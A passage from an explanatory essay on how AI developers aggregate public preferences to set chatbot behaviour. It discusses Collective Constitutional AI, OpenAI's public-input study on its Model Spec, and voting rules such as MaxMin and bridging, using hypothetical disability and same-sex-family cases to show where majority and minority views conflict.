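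Gârbacea accepts that personalised models could trap people in their current values and make manipulation easier. She replies that aggregation has a similar drawback, citing a study in which essays written with heavy use of language models were nearly 70% more likely to stay neutral on a contested question. She therefore proposes "bounded personalization", in which style, tone and detail could vary freely. Value-laden topics would need safeguards, such as user control and exposure to other views. Standards for factual accuracy and avoiding harm to third parties would be the same for everyone.

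The father's question falls on the boundary. The chatbot may adapt to his taste for pity if it is only a matter of tone, but shouldn't if pity harms the boy. Raters disagreed about which it is, so someone has to settle that before personalisation can begin.

### Asking people to rate principles

People can also rate written principles, which a model then applies. The father might like answer A and still agree that a chatbot should treat disabled people as equals. A principle with broad support could then count against an answer that most people approve of.

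Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project tried this in 2023, and Huang, Siddarth and colleagues reported the results in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). About 1,000 Americans, chosen to reflect the population in age, gender, income and region, used an online platform called Polis to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns. The researchers then kept statements that had support in both groups, using the stricter bridging score, which multiplies the groups' approval rates.

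The researchers rewrote these statements as a constitution and trained a small version of Claude on it, with an AI judge choosing between answers according to the principles. They trained a second model on Anthropic's own constitution for comparison. The two constitutions overlapped by roughly half. The public's version had more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, including a principle about being understanding and flexible towards people with disabilities.

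The models scored about equally well on language and maths tests, people found them similarly helpful and harmless, and their answers reflected similar political opinions. The publicly guided model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, including disability. In 2024, Anthropic added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

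That principle would probably lead an AI judge to choose B for the father, even though 70% of raters prefer A. But the judge could also classify calling the boy brave as respectful. Principles that opposed groups support are often general enough for each group to interpret them differently, and the choice of response then depends on the model's interpretation, which the vote didn't specify.

OpenAI's study, *Collective alignment: public input on our Model Spec* (August 2025), relied more on examples. OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to contested questions and explain their choices. It then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec and compared the rankings. People mostly agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, which its staff reviewed.

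OpenAI adopted some of these amendments, largely as clarifications, and held back others. Many participants wanted ChatGPT to write erotica for adults, which OpenAI accepted in principle but postponed. It refused to allow political messages tailored to particular people, because of the risk of mass manipulation. The public gave evidence but had no authority in Coyne's sense. If the father's question had been in the study, the 70 to 30 vote for A would have been a reason to review the document, but OpenAI's staff would have made the final decision.

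Neither company has since handed over that authority. Anthropic's own staff wrote most of the much longer constitution that the company published in January 2026, with comments from outside experts.

### When the minority is the intolerant side

Suppose a mother asks the same chatbot how to explain that a boy in her son's class has two fathers. Answer C says that some children have two fathers and that the boy's family is like any other. Answer D says that people disagree about such families and that her son should ask her what to believe. Of 100 raters, 70 approve of C, and the other 30 find it demeaning to their religion. D is acceptable to both groups, with 60% of the 70 and 90% of the 30 approving of it.

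The numbers are the same as in the wheelchair case, so the counting rules treat D as they treated B. Rules that stopped a majority from pitying a disabled boy now help a minority present another boy's family as a matter of dispute. MaxMin gives C only 23% of the time, and bridging between the two groups favors D by 75% to 50%. A proportional rule gives the objectors three decisions in ten, and a jury's decision depends on who sits on it.

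No formula can solve this problem if its only input is who approved of what. It must give the same result for two identical tables of ratings, even if the minority in one objects to being treated as inferior and the minority in the other objects to someone else being treated as an equal. Asking how strongly people feel wouldn't help, because both minorities may feel equally strongly. A majority score can't distinguish these two cases either. It gets the second one right only because most of these raters happen to be tolerant, and it would have given the wrong result for the interracial couple in 1958.

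The developer can also record more than approval. Many of the 30 who object to A are disabled, while C describes gay parents and their children, who are probably not among its critics. A rule that gave extra weight to the people an answer is about would therefore choose B and C. But that rule relies on a moral principle, close to Dworkin's, that people should have more say over their own standing than others do. The religious parents could also argue that C is about them, because it concerns what their children learn.

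Developers could also set limits before collecting ratings. They would exclude answers that deny someone equal standing because of disability, race, religion or sexuality, then use ratings to choose among the rest. Many democracies do something similar with constitutions that protect certain rights from an ordinary vote. Raters would never see an answer telling the mother that the boy's family is sinful, no matter how many of them would have approved of it. The 30 could still influence tone, and the same limits would protect them from an answer that mocked their faith.

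Such limits work best in flagrant cases. Answer A is well meant, and D only reports a real disagreement. Reasonable people could differ about whether either denies anyone equal standing, so a developer would still need ratings, or its own judgement, to choose between the answers in both cases.

At present, the developer usually also sets the limits. Collective Constitutional AI removed hateful statements before participants could vote on them, and OpenAI's staff overruled the public on political messages. Both decisions were sensible, but both put the company's judgement above the ratings. A public vote on the limits would bring back the original problem, since a majority would be deciding how far to restrain itself. Leaving the limits to courts or experts also has risks, since both have made serious mistakes.

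Gârbacea suggests setting the boundaries through open deliberation and giving people ways to challenge them, much as legal systems make rules for citizens who disagree about values. Publishing the boundaries would at least let outsiders see and contest them, which they can't do with a weighting hidden inside a reward model.

A developer can sometimes adopt limits from institutions that have a better claim to set them. Most countries have ratified the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which commits governments to combat stereotypes about disabled people. No comparable treaty covers families with two fathers, and national laws on them conflict. The developer must then either choose a limit itself or let each government choose one for its own gay citizens.
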